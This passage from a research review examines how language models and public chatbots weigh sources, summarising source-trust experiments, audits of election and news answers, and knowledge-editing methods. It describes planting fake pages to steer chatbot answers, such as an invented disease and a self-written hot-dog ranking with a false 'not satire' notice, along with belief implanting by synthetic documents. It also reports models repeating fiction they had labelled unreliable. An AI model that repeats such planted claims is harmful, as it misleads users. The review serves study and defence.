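*The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) also shows the effect of seeing sources side by side. Ahdritz and Kleiman invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, and generated texts about them in the style of particular websites. The better sources included *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times*. The worst were a fan fiction site, 4chan and rambling texts with no author. They gave each text a web address and told models in the prompts to disregard untrustworthy sources.

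In the first task, only one text was relevant to the question, and it came from one of the worst sources. The model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In the second, a text from a better source contradicted the bad one. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary using a good and a bad text, each with a detail that the other lacked. These are the error rates when the bad text was fan fiction and the good one imitated *Britannica*:

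| Task | GPT-4o (2024) | o3 (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from fan fiction alone | 99.8% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Choose the encyclopedia's figure | 24.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Keep the fan fiction out of a summary | 29.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia over the story when the two disagreed, so it evidently distinguished between them. But when the story was its only source, it almost always repeated the story's figure.

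If a model has no other information about an agency's budget, a figure from an unreliable text may still be more probable than any other single figure. By Bayes' rule, then, repeating the story's figure isn't unreasonable as a guess. But it is a mistake to give it as the answer after an instruction to answer only from trustworthy sources. A user who sees only the answer can't tell that it came from fiction.

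Models sometimes correctly identified a source as bad and used it anyway. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction was "not a factual source", but its summary then named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman saw this repeatedly, and found that the early warning lost its effect as the model's reasoning went on.

Another test used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, with a trivial contradiction inserted into each pair, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 29% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 24%. Nearly all of Gemini's failures were "I don't know" answers. When it was asked to explain one of these, its explanation called Reuters the more trustworthy source but still didn't choose the Reuters version.

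The test covers sources that were never reliable, and Ahdritz and Kleiman leave outdated ones to future work, which they expect to be harder.

### Repetition

Several weak sources can justifiably outweigh one strong source if they are independent. Suppose a government registry that is right 80% of the time gives one answer, and two social media users who are each right 70% of the time give another. If one of the two answers must be right and both seemed equally likely beforehand, the registry multiplies the odds of its answer by 4. The two users together multiply the odds of theirs by (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4, so their answer is slightly more probable, at 58%. If both posts came from the same user, that answer's probability should be only 37%.

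Schuster and colleagues tested how models handle these cases by setting one table from a government agency against social media users who disagreed with it:

| How the users' version appeared | Average change from a single post by one user |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |

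When the prompt contained two tables with the users' answer, whether from one user or two, all 13 models switched to it from the agency's answer. A second copy from the same user had almost as much effect as a table from a second user, though it added no evidence. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the models kept the agency's answer, even though two people now supported the users' answer. The models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

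Repeating a table with no source had the same effect, and models could then choose it over a single table from a named source. The models tested were open models from 2024 and 2025 that had to answer without reasoning first, so newer assistants may be less vulnerable. A search for Norway's capital and ferries could still return ten copies of the satirical story. Removing duplicates would help with exact copies, but it could also discard reports from people who had each checked the facts.

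### The user, the document and the model's own knowledge

In a conversation, a claim may come from the user or a document, and either may conflict with what the model learned in training. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied all three sources together in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They tested 27 models and model versions from 2024 and 2025, in the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. A prompt could include a claim from the user, a claim from a document, both or neither, and each claim could be right or wrong.

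They estimated how much each source affected the odds of a right final answer. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, a correct claim from the user multiplied these odds by 7.9, and one from a document by 10.5. Already knowing the answer multiplied them by 70. Across all the models, documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 comparisons. Base Llama models gave slightly more weight to users, and the versions trained as assistants gave more to documents. When the claims were longer and more closely tied to the question, the difference between users and documents nearly disappeared.

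No single weighting of user against document is right here, because the prompts don't show how reliable either one is. But a general preference for documents can do harm. For example, if a user correctly says that Cole runs Harrow and an old page in the context names Adams, that preference favours the wrong answer.

The test also measured whether models could tell good corrections from bad ones. When a model's answer was wrong, it accepted a correct claim 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and the set of questions. When its answer was right, it resisted a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time. Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it accepts at least half of the correct claims but resists fewer than half of the wrong ones. Depending on the test, 67% to 96% of the models met this definition.

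### When the prompt states how reliable a source is

In most of these experiments, the model has to judge a source from its name. If the prompt gives the source's accuracy, the model has the main number it needs to apply Bayes' rule.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested three small reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 on multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", or attributed the same hint to the user's friend or dog. They sampled 200 to 500 answers to each version of a question to estimate how the hint changed the probability of each answer. All three hints made the suggested answer more likely. The professor's had the largest effect, and the dog's had about the same effect as the friend's.

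On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about the same factor whether the model had first given that answer a probability of 10% or 90%. Bayes' rule also multiplies the odds by a factor, but that factor comes from the source's accuracy. In these models the factor also varied widely between questions, and the questions on which a hint from a friend raised the odds a lot were mostly the same ones on which a hint from a dog did.

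Guo and colleagues then told the Qwen and Gemma models how often an adviser was right. With four options, and wrong advice spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the rule becomes

new odds = old odds × 3r / (1 − r)

An adviser who is right 25% of the time is guessing, so the factor is 1 and the advice should have no effect. An adviser who is never right gives a factor of 0, which rules out the suggested answer. Yet both models became substantially more likely to choose the suggested answer in both cases. They responded correctly when told directly that an answer was wrong, so they seem to fail to work out what 0% accuracy implies. A hint from an openly malicious adviser also slightly raised the likelihood of choosing the suggested answer.

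Training that rewards a model for following hints may be one cause. When Guo and colleagues gave a tiny artificial model equal rewards for following an informative and an uninformative source, it learned to follow both, though it still followed the informative one more. They couldn't check whether this had happened to the real models because they didn't have the training records.

Larger models can make good use of a source's accuracy record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both from 2025), a 20-week log of river forecasts by two villagers. One had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. On a 100-point scale, the models' confidence in a new forecast was 15.5 to 41.1 points higher when the better forecaster supported it than when the other did. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule would put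 the forecast's probability at about 90% with the better forecaster's support and 50% with the other's, a gap of 40 points. Qwen3.5-27B came close to this gap, while Llama 3.3 70B gave the record less than half the weight it deserved.

Both results can be true, because Guan measured the gap between a good source and a useless one. A model could show a large gap and still give some weight to the forecaster who was right only half the time. The models in Guo's experiment were also much smaller, with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

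Guan's models were more cautious about extending a record to other subjects. Five of the six gave more weight to the better forecaster's claims about hidden natural causes, such as goat pens causing a fever, but hardly any more to claims that spirits caused it. Some caution is reasonable, because forecasting river levels well is weak evidence of expertise in either subject. Similarly, accurate financial reporting doesn't make a newspaper reliable on medicine, and Learn2Discern's single score for each news site can't reflect such differences.

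### Which instructions help

Telling a model to ignore a source's name has mostly failed. When Khan and colleagues instructed models not to favour any news outlet, their preferences barely changed and sometimes grew. Song and colleagues told five models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices, but the preferred shop's share of choices moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. Error rates on the SMeL Test were high even though every prompt warned against unreliable sources.

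Specific information worked better. When a page gave no price, the models tested by Song and colleagues treated their preferred shops as cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preferred shop's share by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the other shop was usually cheap reduced it by 7 to 23 points, although this only replaced one assumption about price with another. A clear goal also helped. Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to put price first when choosing between Amazon sellers, and it picked the cheapest 70% of the time, up from 48%.

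In Learn2Discern, asking a model to rate a site before answering raised source discernment, but only to 0.09, which is still very low. Telling models to follow Bayes' rule also raised it, but made them change their answers too much and abandon more correct ones. Asking models whether their first answer had been right helped them keep correct answers. General step-by-step reasoning improved two measures related to truth. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend including such instructions in systems that search the web, since they add little overhead.

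Repetition was harder to counter. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition influence them. This reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference for government agencies. They then finetuned Gemma 3 4B, a small 2025 model, to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original model answered them without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 78% to 79%, even for kinds of sources that the finetuning hadn't included.

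Instructions can also change how much a model relies on its own knowledge rather than outside claims. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to rely only on its own knowledge, it resisted wrong claims 57% of the time, up from 45%, and accepted correct ones no less often. Telling it to rely only on the user lowered the rate at which it resisted wrong claims to 33%.

Finetuning on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting claims had a larger effect. In the version of Qwen3-8B that answers without reasoning first, it raised resistance to wrong claims from 18% to 67% but lowered acceptance of correct ones from 92% to 65%. That trade-off matters for facts that change after a model's training cutoff. If a model learned that Baker runs Harrow, a true report of Cole's appointment conflicts with its answer just as a false report would. Training a model to keep its own answers could therefore make it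 reject accurate news more often.

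## Reports from public chatbots: jokes, invented sources and old news

In the experiments so far, researchers controlled the training text or the prompt. With a public chatbot, outsiders usually control only the question, and they often can't tell whether an answer came from the model's weights or from a page that its search tool fetched. But if a chatbot repeats a claim that first went online yesterday, it must have found the claim by searching, because no chatbot's training data is that recent.

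### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google made AI Overviews available to everyone in the United States. These are short answers, written by a language model, that appear above the search results. Within days people were sharing odd ones, including advice to put glue on pizza, which came from an old Reddit joke. Another told people to eat rocks. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that the recommended amount was one to three rocks a day and traced the idea to *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper.

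Both pieces of advice were jokes, and both came from retrieved pages. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, explained that the company had designed *AI Overviews* to show only information that top search results supported. Errors usually occurred because the system had misread the query, misread a page or had few good pages to draw on. Hardly anyone had ever asked how many rocks to eat or written about the question seriously, a gap that Google calls a "data void". The satirical article filled that gap, and the overview linked to a copy that a geological software company had republished on its website.

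On *The Onion*'s site, readers can see from the masthead that the article is satire. The copy appeared on the website of a company that would normally be a credible source on rocks, so a careful reader could have recognized the satire only from the absurdity of the advice. The ferry story could gain credibility in the same way if a shipping company republished it. The glue joke kept more of its clues, since it was an anonymous comment in a forum thread. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reported that some of the comments behind the odd answers were about ten years old. Their age did no harm in this case, because the advice to put glue on pizza was already wrong when it was posted.

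Google made more than a dozen changes. It limited the use of satire and humour, and of forum posts that could give misleading advice, and it stopped showing overviews for some nonsensical questions. These changes exclude certain kinds of pages and questions without checking whether a statement is true. Limiting forum posts also excludes some useful material, because forums often contain what Google calls "authentic, first-hand information". Filtering out satire requires recognising jokes on ordinary websites too, such as a geology company's.

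### An invented disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They planted it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review.

The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), has an ordinary-looking abstract that reports a randomised trial with fifty participants, a control group and a statistically significant result. A specialist might have noticed that the abstract mentions skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI, and gives the wavelength of the blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. Further down, the signs are obvious to anyone. The methods section describes the participants as "made-up individuals", and the funding came from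 the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The listed authors, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, don't exist.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes, citing *Nature*, the chatbots' answers in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease, bixonimania, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of the questions named the disease, and others were about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

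Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show students how text passes from Common Crawl into a model, but the April answers almost certainly came from searches rather than training. The team had published its first blog post only in March 2024, and the second preprint went online on 6 May. Developers take much longer than a few weeks to collect text, train a model and release it. Later answers could have come from either route. A search for an invented word is also a complete data void, because only the planted pages contain it.

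The chatbots were less likely to diagnose the disease from symptoms alone. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes a conversation that began with pink eyelids. The chatbot first proposed conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses.

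Some researchers were no more careful. A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, but she describes no test that separated the citation's effect from that of the original pages. The citation also repeated the claim in a more credible source than an unreviewed preprint, and readers had to click through to the preprint to see the signs that it was fake.

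Some chatbots were still suggesting bixonimania in 2026 when given symptoms. The preprint server withdrew the second paper on 10 April that year, nearly two years after posting it. After *Nature* described the hoax the same month, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. These corrections are weak evidence that the chatbots had become better at judging sources, because a search for the name now returns articles explaining that the disease is fake. Testing their judgement would require another invented disease that nobody had yet exposed.

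### An invented contest

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain recounts how in February 2026 he spent 20 minutes writing an article called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for his personal website. He based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that never took place and put himself first. That one article was enough for Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT to be repeating the claim less than 24 hours later, so they must have retrieved the page.

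Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, and Germain doesn't establish why. Claude may have treated the page as unreliable, its search may have missed the page, or it may not have searched at all. Only the first explanation would show that Claude was better at weighing sources.

Some answers warned that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then added the words "this is not satire" to his article, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously. This false notice in a retrieved page apparently affected the answers, whereas plain warnings on planted documents in the earlier training experiments did little to stop a model from learning plausible falsehoods. A careful reader would give such a notice little weight, because any author can write one. Better clues were that the winner had written the ranking himself and that no other site had reported the contest.

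A second invented page, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, also worked. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched for the officers during the conversation and got an AI Overview describing two of them. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* tried to take the hot-dog title by publishing an article about a later contest in Paris that she had supposedly won, but the chatbot she was targeting still named Germain.

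Germain guesses that more pages mentioned his victory by then, including his own BBC article, which said that it was false. If he is right, an article debunking the claim helped it persist by repeating it. That would resemble the controlled tests in which models responded more to repeated text than to the number of independent sources, but nobody has tested his explanation. The search tool may instead have ranked his pages higher.

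Germain found businesses using the same trick to influence answers about health products and retirement accounts, through sponsored articles or rankings they had written themselves. Google told him that its ranking systems keep search results "99% spam-free" and that it was working on the problem. OpenAI said that it acts against covert attempts to influence its tools.

### From incidents to error rates

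These cases show that public chatbots can repeat jokes and inventions, but not how often they do. People share an answer because it is absurd, and Google said that many of the screenshots circulating in May 2024 were fakes. Osmanovic Thunström and Germain chose subjects on which they had written nearly every page. Even a tool that gave an absurd answer to only one query in a million would give 1,000 such answers per billion queries. Google reported that fewer than one in 7 million queries with an overview led to a breach of its content policies, but an answer can be wrong without breaching a policy.

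An audit gives a better estimate because it asks several chatbots the same set of questions and grades every answer. Elections are a popular subject, partly because officials publish the correct deadlines and rules. Election questions are also useful for finding outdated facts, because the dates on an official page about the last election can be wrong for the next one.

Two errors from a 2024 audit of five models show the difference between outdated and false claims. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Llama 2 generated the claim that Californians could vote by text message, which has never been true anywhere in the United States. PBS reported that four of the five models also gave answers stating that Nevada voters couldn't register in the last weeks before an election, although the state has allowed registration on election day since 2019. This looks like an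 outdated rule, but it could also be another state's, since many states close registration weeks in advance. Most of the testers judged about half of all the answers inaccurate, but the models are now obsolete.

### Voting questions in October 2026

The largest recent audit covered 63 closely contested races in the US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an analysis by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good of 151,872 answers from seven tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions resemble what people type.

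In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained outdated or inaccurate information. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have made someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's about one in four and ChatGPT's about one in ten.

The audit doesn't separate outdated answers from answers that were never true. In one of its examples, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Those dates could have come from an earlier election or another state, or been made up. States United's *AI and Elections*, which describes a smaller audit of ChatGPT and Google's AI, warns separately about answers with the wrong year, the wrong state or an outdated source. An auditor could tell some of these errors apart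 by comparing each wrong date with the calendars of past elections and other states. This would help developers choose a fix, because giving a model newer pages would correct a date from 2024 but wouldn't stop it from applying Ohio's rules to Michigan.

It is also unclear how many errors came from memory. The seven tools gave about ten citations per answer on average, so most answers probably drew on retrieved pages. Anthropic ran its own tests with more than 600 prompts about the midterms and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. But the nonprofit reached Claude partly through an API, an interface for software developers, where a model may run without the chatbot's usual instructions and tools.

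When NPR asked Anthropic about the results, the company raised this objection and said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected that a different test, in which NPR had pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, did not represent normal use.

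On 20 October, partway through the sampled month, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT was now using voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. ChatGPT may therefore have had access to different information at the beginning and end of October.

The choice of questions also affects the rates. When de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue audited chatbots before the midterms, they chose states partly because their voting rules had recently changed or might soon change. That is a sensible way to find outdated answers, but a rate from those states would probably exaggerate the risk to the average voter.

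### News questions and what counts as an error

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a similar audit for news. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), professional journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Pew Research Center puts the sample at 3,000 answers. The published rates depend heavily on what the graders counted, as they do in the voting audit:

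| Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| News, 2025 | Any problem | 81% |
| News, 2025 | At least one significant problem | 45% |
| News, 2025 | A serious problem with sources | 31% |
| News, 2025 | A major accuracy problem, including invented or outdated details | 20% |
| How to vote, October 2026 | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| How to vote, October 2026 | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
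| All election questions, 2026 | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| All election questions, 2026 | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |

The most widely quoted figure, 45%, is the share of news answers that failed, not the share that were false. An entirely true answer could fail because it credited the wrong broadcaster or gave no source. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reported that 76% of Gemini's answers had a significant problem, mostly because of poor sourcing. Missing sources still matter because they make factual errors harder to catch.

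The 20% figure is more relevant here, but it combines invented details with outdated ones. The results were somewhat better than those of a smaller BBC study published in February 2025. The newer study is more than a year old, and all four companies have since replaced their models, so its rates don't describe the chatbots of December 2026. The table also can't show a trend, because the two audits used different questions, tools and grading rules.

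*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were "incomplete or outdated". This category is even broader, because an incomplete answer may contain only true and current statements.

### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that an error rate of 14% may be less bad than it sounds, because people who didn't ask a chatbot would have looked elsewhere and might have made mistakes there too. A year earlier, he said, he would have told voters to prefer an ordinary web search, but the AI tools were becoming more accurate.

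NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots' answers to neutral and leading questions, which most audits don't do. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, and the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

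In July 2026 the researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and to four search engines. An answer counted as a full debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time on average. All six rejected the claim about the monastery.

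NPR compared the chatbots with search engines by counting how often each completely failed to challenge a false story. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard was lenient for search, because one accurate link was enough to pass, whether or not a reader would have clicked on it. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines.

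The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on few answers. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links. After NPR showed Microsoft the failed queries, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, which removed those errors but made that part of the test impossible to repeat.

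The chatbots also handled provenance well in some answers and badly in others. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine. A careful reader would have looked for the article on *Le Point*'s own site. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

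Fifteen stories are too few to rank the chatbots precisely. The stories were also all false from the start, so the test doesn't show whether chatbots are also better than search engines at avoiding outdated facts. Propaganda is in one way easier to avoid, because fact-checkers publish articles that name the false claim and explain what is wrong with it, while hardly anyone does this for outdated facts such as an old registration deadline.

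The supply of such corrections seems to matter. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools made more errors where questionable sources were common and reliable ones scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles could greatly improve models' answers once the articles entered the training data. But chatbots don't always use published corrections. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, before and after publishing articles about them, and multiple models gave misinformation both times. These models may have had no correction to find before publication, but afterwards they either didn't retrieve the correction or didn't follow it.

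## Trials of knowledge editing

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights and is meant to make it state a new fact in place of an old one. Suppose a model's training text ended in December 2024, so it still names Baker as the head of Harrow. Its developer could train a new model on newer text, but that would be a very expensive way to change one name. An editing method changes only a small part of the weights and is intended to leave everything else the model has learned intact.

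### How a direct edit works

Direct editing builds on the research into recall by Kevin Meng, Mor Geva and their colleagues. In their account, MLPs in the early and middle layers look up what the model has learned about "Harrow". The last weight matrix in such an MLP, W, behaves roughly like a lookup table. It takes in a list of numbers that represents the company, the key k, and puts out another list, the value v, that carries facts about it:

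W k = v

The method first searches for a new value, v₁, that makes the model answer "Cole". It then needs a change to the matrix, Δ, that makes Harrow's key k₁ produce this value. The simplest one is

Δ = (v₁ − W k₁) k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀ k₁)

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes a change of this kind to one layer, for one fact at a time.

The edit can also affect other companies, because their values come from the same matrix. In a toy model whose keys have only two numbers, suppose Harrow's key is (0.6, 0.8) and the key for Marsh, another toolmaker, is (1, 0). If R is the change in value that turns "Baker" into "Cole", the formula gives Δ = R × (0.6, 0.8). Harrow's value changes by R, as intended, but Marsh's changes by 0.6R, and the model may start naming Cole as the head of Marsh too.

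Meng and colleagues' next method, MEMIT, handles thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It also balances the new facts against a sample of old ones, usually 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write its solution for successive edits as

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K_p K_pᵀ + K₁ K₁ᵀ + K₀ K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of the facts to change, K_p those of earlier edits and K₀ those of the facts to keep. R is now the whole set of changes in value. The result is a compromise, so each edit still shifts the old facts a little.

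AlphaEdit instead removes from the change whatever would affect the old facts. It multiplies Δ by a projection matrix P, chosen so that Δ P K₀ = 0, and therefore

(W + Δ P) K₀ = W K₀

In the toy model, protecting Marsh means that the first number in the change must be zero. The edit becomes R × (0, 1.25). Marsh's value stays the same, and Harrow's changes by 1.25 × 0.8 × R, which is exactly R. The full solution also protects earlier edits and includes a term, the identity matrix I, that keeps the change small:

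Δ_AlphaEdit = R K₁ᵀ P (K_p K_pᵀ P + K₁ K₁ᵀ P + I)⁻¹

If Harrow's key were also (1, 0), the projection would block the edit. In a real model, the sampled facts use nearly every direction at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues treat directions that these facts barely use as free. The method does not guarantee that facts outside the sample will be preserved.

After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with the editing method AlphaEdit, 65.7% with MEMIT and 64.4% with ROME. The edits were deliberately false claims, so the model couldn't have learned them in training. But the score for related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit.

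### What should follow from one edit

Changing the answer to "Who runs Harrow?" is only the beginning. If the edit worked as real news of Cole's appointment should, the model would also get these questions right:

| Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| Who runs Harrow Tools Ltd (the firm's full name)? | Cole |
| Which company does Cole run? | Harrow |
| What was Baker's job at Harrow? | Former chief executive |
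| Who ran Harrow in 2024? | Baker |
| Where did Harrow's chief executive study? | Wherever Cole studied |
| Where is Harrow's head office? | The same place as before |

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these further changes ripple effects and built a test for them, RippleEdits. They found that prominent editing methods often failed to make the related changes consistently. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives example questions from the test for an edit that changes the name of the musician Prince's sibling. The edited model should also give the new name when asked for the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson" or of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Its answer about the sibling's profession should change too, but its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

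*RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on questions that require two or more steps, and that their performance falls as the number of steps grows. This may be because an edit changes what the model retrieves for Harrow's key, while a question about Baker's career starts from Baker's key, which the edit doesn't target. To answer the question about the chief executive's university, the model has to arrive at "Cole" and then look up Cole, but by then it may already have passed the layers that look up facts. An edit can even change one expression of a fact and miss another. For example, edits to a model's current year changed its verb tenses but not the year it stated.

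*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) used real changes over time to measure how often edits left a model with contradictions. The rate was 30.1% with AlphaEdit and 33.7% with WISE, a method that keeps its edits in separate copies of some weights. It was 0.5% with a new method that trains the model on how the old fact was replaced by the new one. The models had probably already learned many of the new facts before the experiment. Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024, answered 60.8% of the two-step questions correctly without any edit. Overwriting a fact can therefore introduce contradictions even when the model already has the right answer.

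### Updating a fact without losing its history

The question about 2024 is hard for an editing method because Baker is still the right answer for that year, even though it is wrong today. The method has to add the new fact without deleting the old one. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explicitly aim for a model that, after an update, answers correctly about both the present and the earlier period.

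To give different answers for 2024 and 2026, an edit at Harrow's key would need the key to differ between the two questions. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, found that it hardly does. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the hidden states at a subject's name in prompts with old and new dates. In the layers that editing methods change, the similarity was at least 0.97, where 1 means that the two states point in the same direction. An edit at that position therefore has nearly the same effect whatever the date:

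‖Δ k_new − Δ k_old‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ × ‖k_new − k_old‖ ≈ 0

The date affects the answer later, after attention has carried it to the end of the prompt. This agrees with patching experiments by Elbadry and colleagues on models from 2024, in which the year took effect at the end of the prompt.

PRISM Edit makes use of this later step. It searches for a single value that gives the right answer in three prompts at once. For Harrow, these would be a prompt dated 2026 (Cole), one dated 2024 (Baker) and one with no date (Cole). Huang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 changes taken from Wikidata, such as new employers and heads of state. Llama 3 8B had to write the right name, a stricter test than preferring it to the old one:

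| Method | Current fact, dated question | Current fact, no date | Past fact, dated question | Both dated questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 9.2% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 11.9% | 14.9% | 13.4% | 4.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 34.1% | 49.6% | 19.4% |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 37.4% |

PRISM Edit did best, but the edited model still answered both dated questions correctly for little more than a third of the changes. The unedited model answered correctly for only 15.7% of the past facts, and every method received the old answer along with the new one. The test therefore mainly measures how well a method can teach two dated answers, and much less how well it preserves existing knowledge.

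In a smaller trial, leaving the prompt without a date out of the search reduced correct answers to undated questions from 69–78% to 36–45%. Huang and colleagues tested only one past and one current answer for each subject, but Harrow would need three.

In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) show more clearly what an update can destroy. They updated Llama 3.1 8B with changes from January 2024 to October 2025, including new company leaders, then asked about events from before 2024. The unedited model got 46% of these older questions right, compared with 11% after updates with ROME and 25% with MEMIT. Accuracy on simple questions about 2024 and 2025 also fell, from 11% to 3% with ROME and 8% with MEMIT, so these edits seem to have damaged recall more generally. WISE left both scores almost unchanged, so it preserved older knowledge mostly by failing to update the model. Ordinary finetuning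 raised accuracy on the simple newer questions to 71%, but lowered it on the older ones to 35%.

### Prompts, direct edits and synthetic documents

An edited model might give the new answer when asked directly, then abandon it under mild questioning. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call belief depth by testing whether a planted claim affected the model's work on related tasks, whether the model maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its hidden states represented the claim like a true statement.

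They compared three ways of planting 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that another model wrote for each claim. The second was AlphaEdit, and the third was synthetic document finetuning, which they had also used in their disclaimer experiment, but this time the machine-written documents had no disclaimers. The claims ranged from plausible events after the model's cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, to subtle technical errors and blatant ones, such as a wrong law of gravity.

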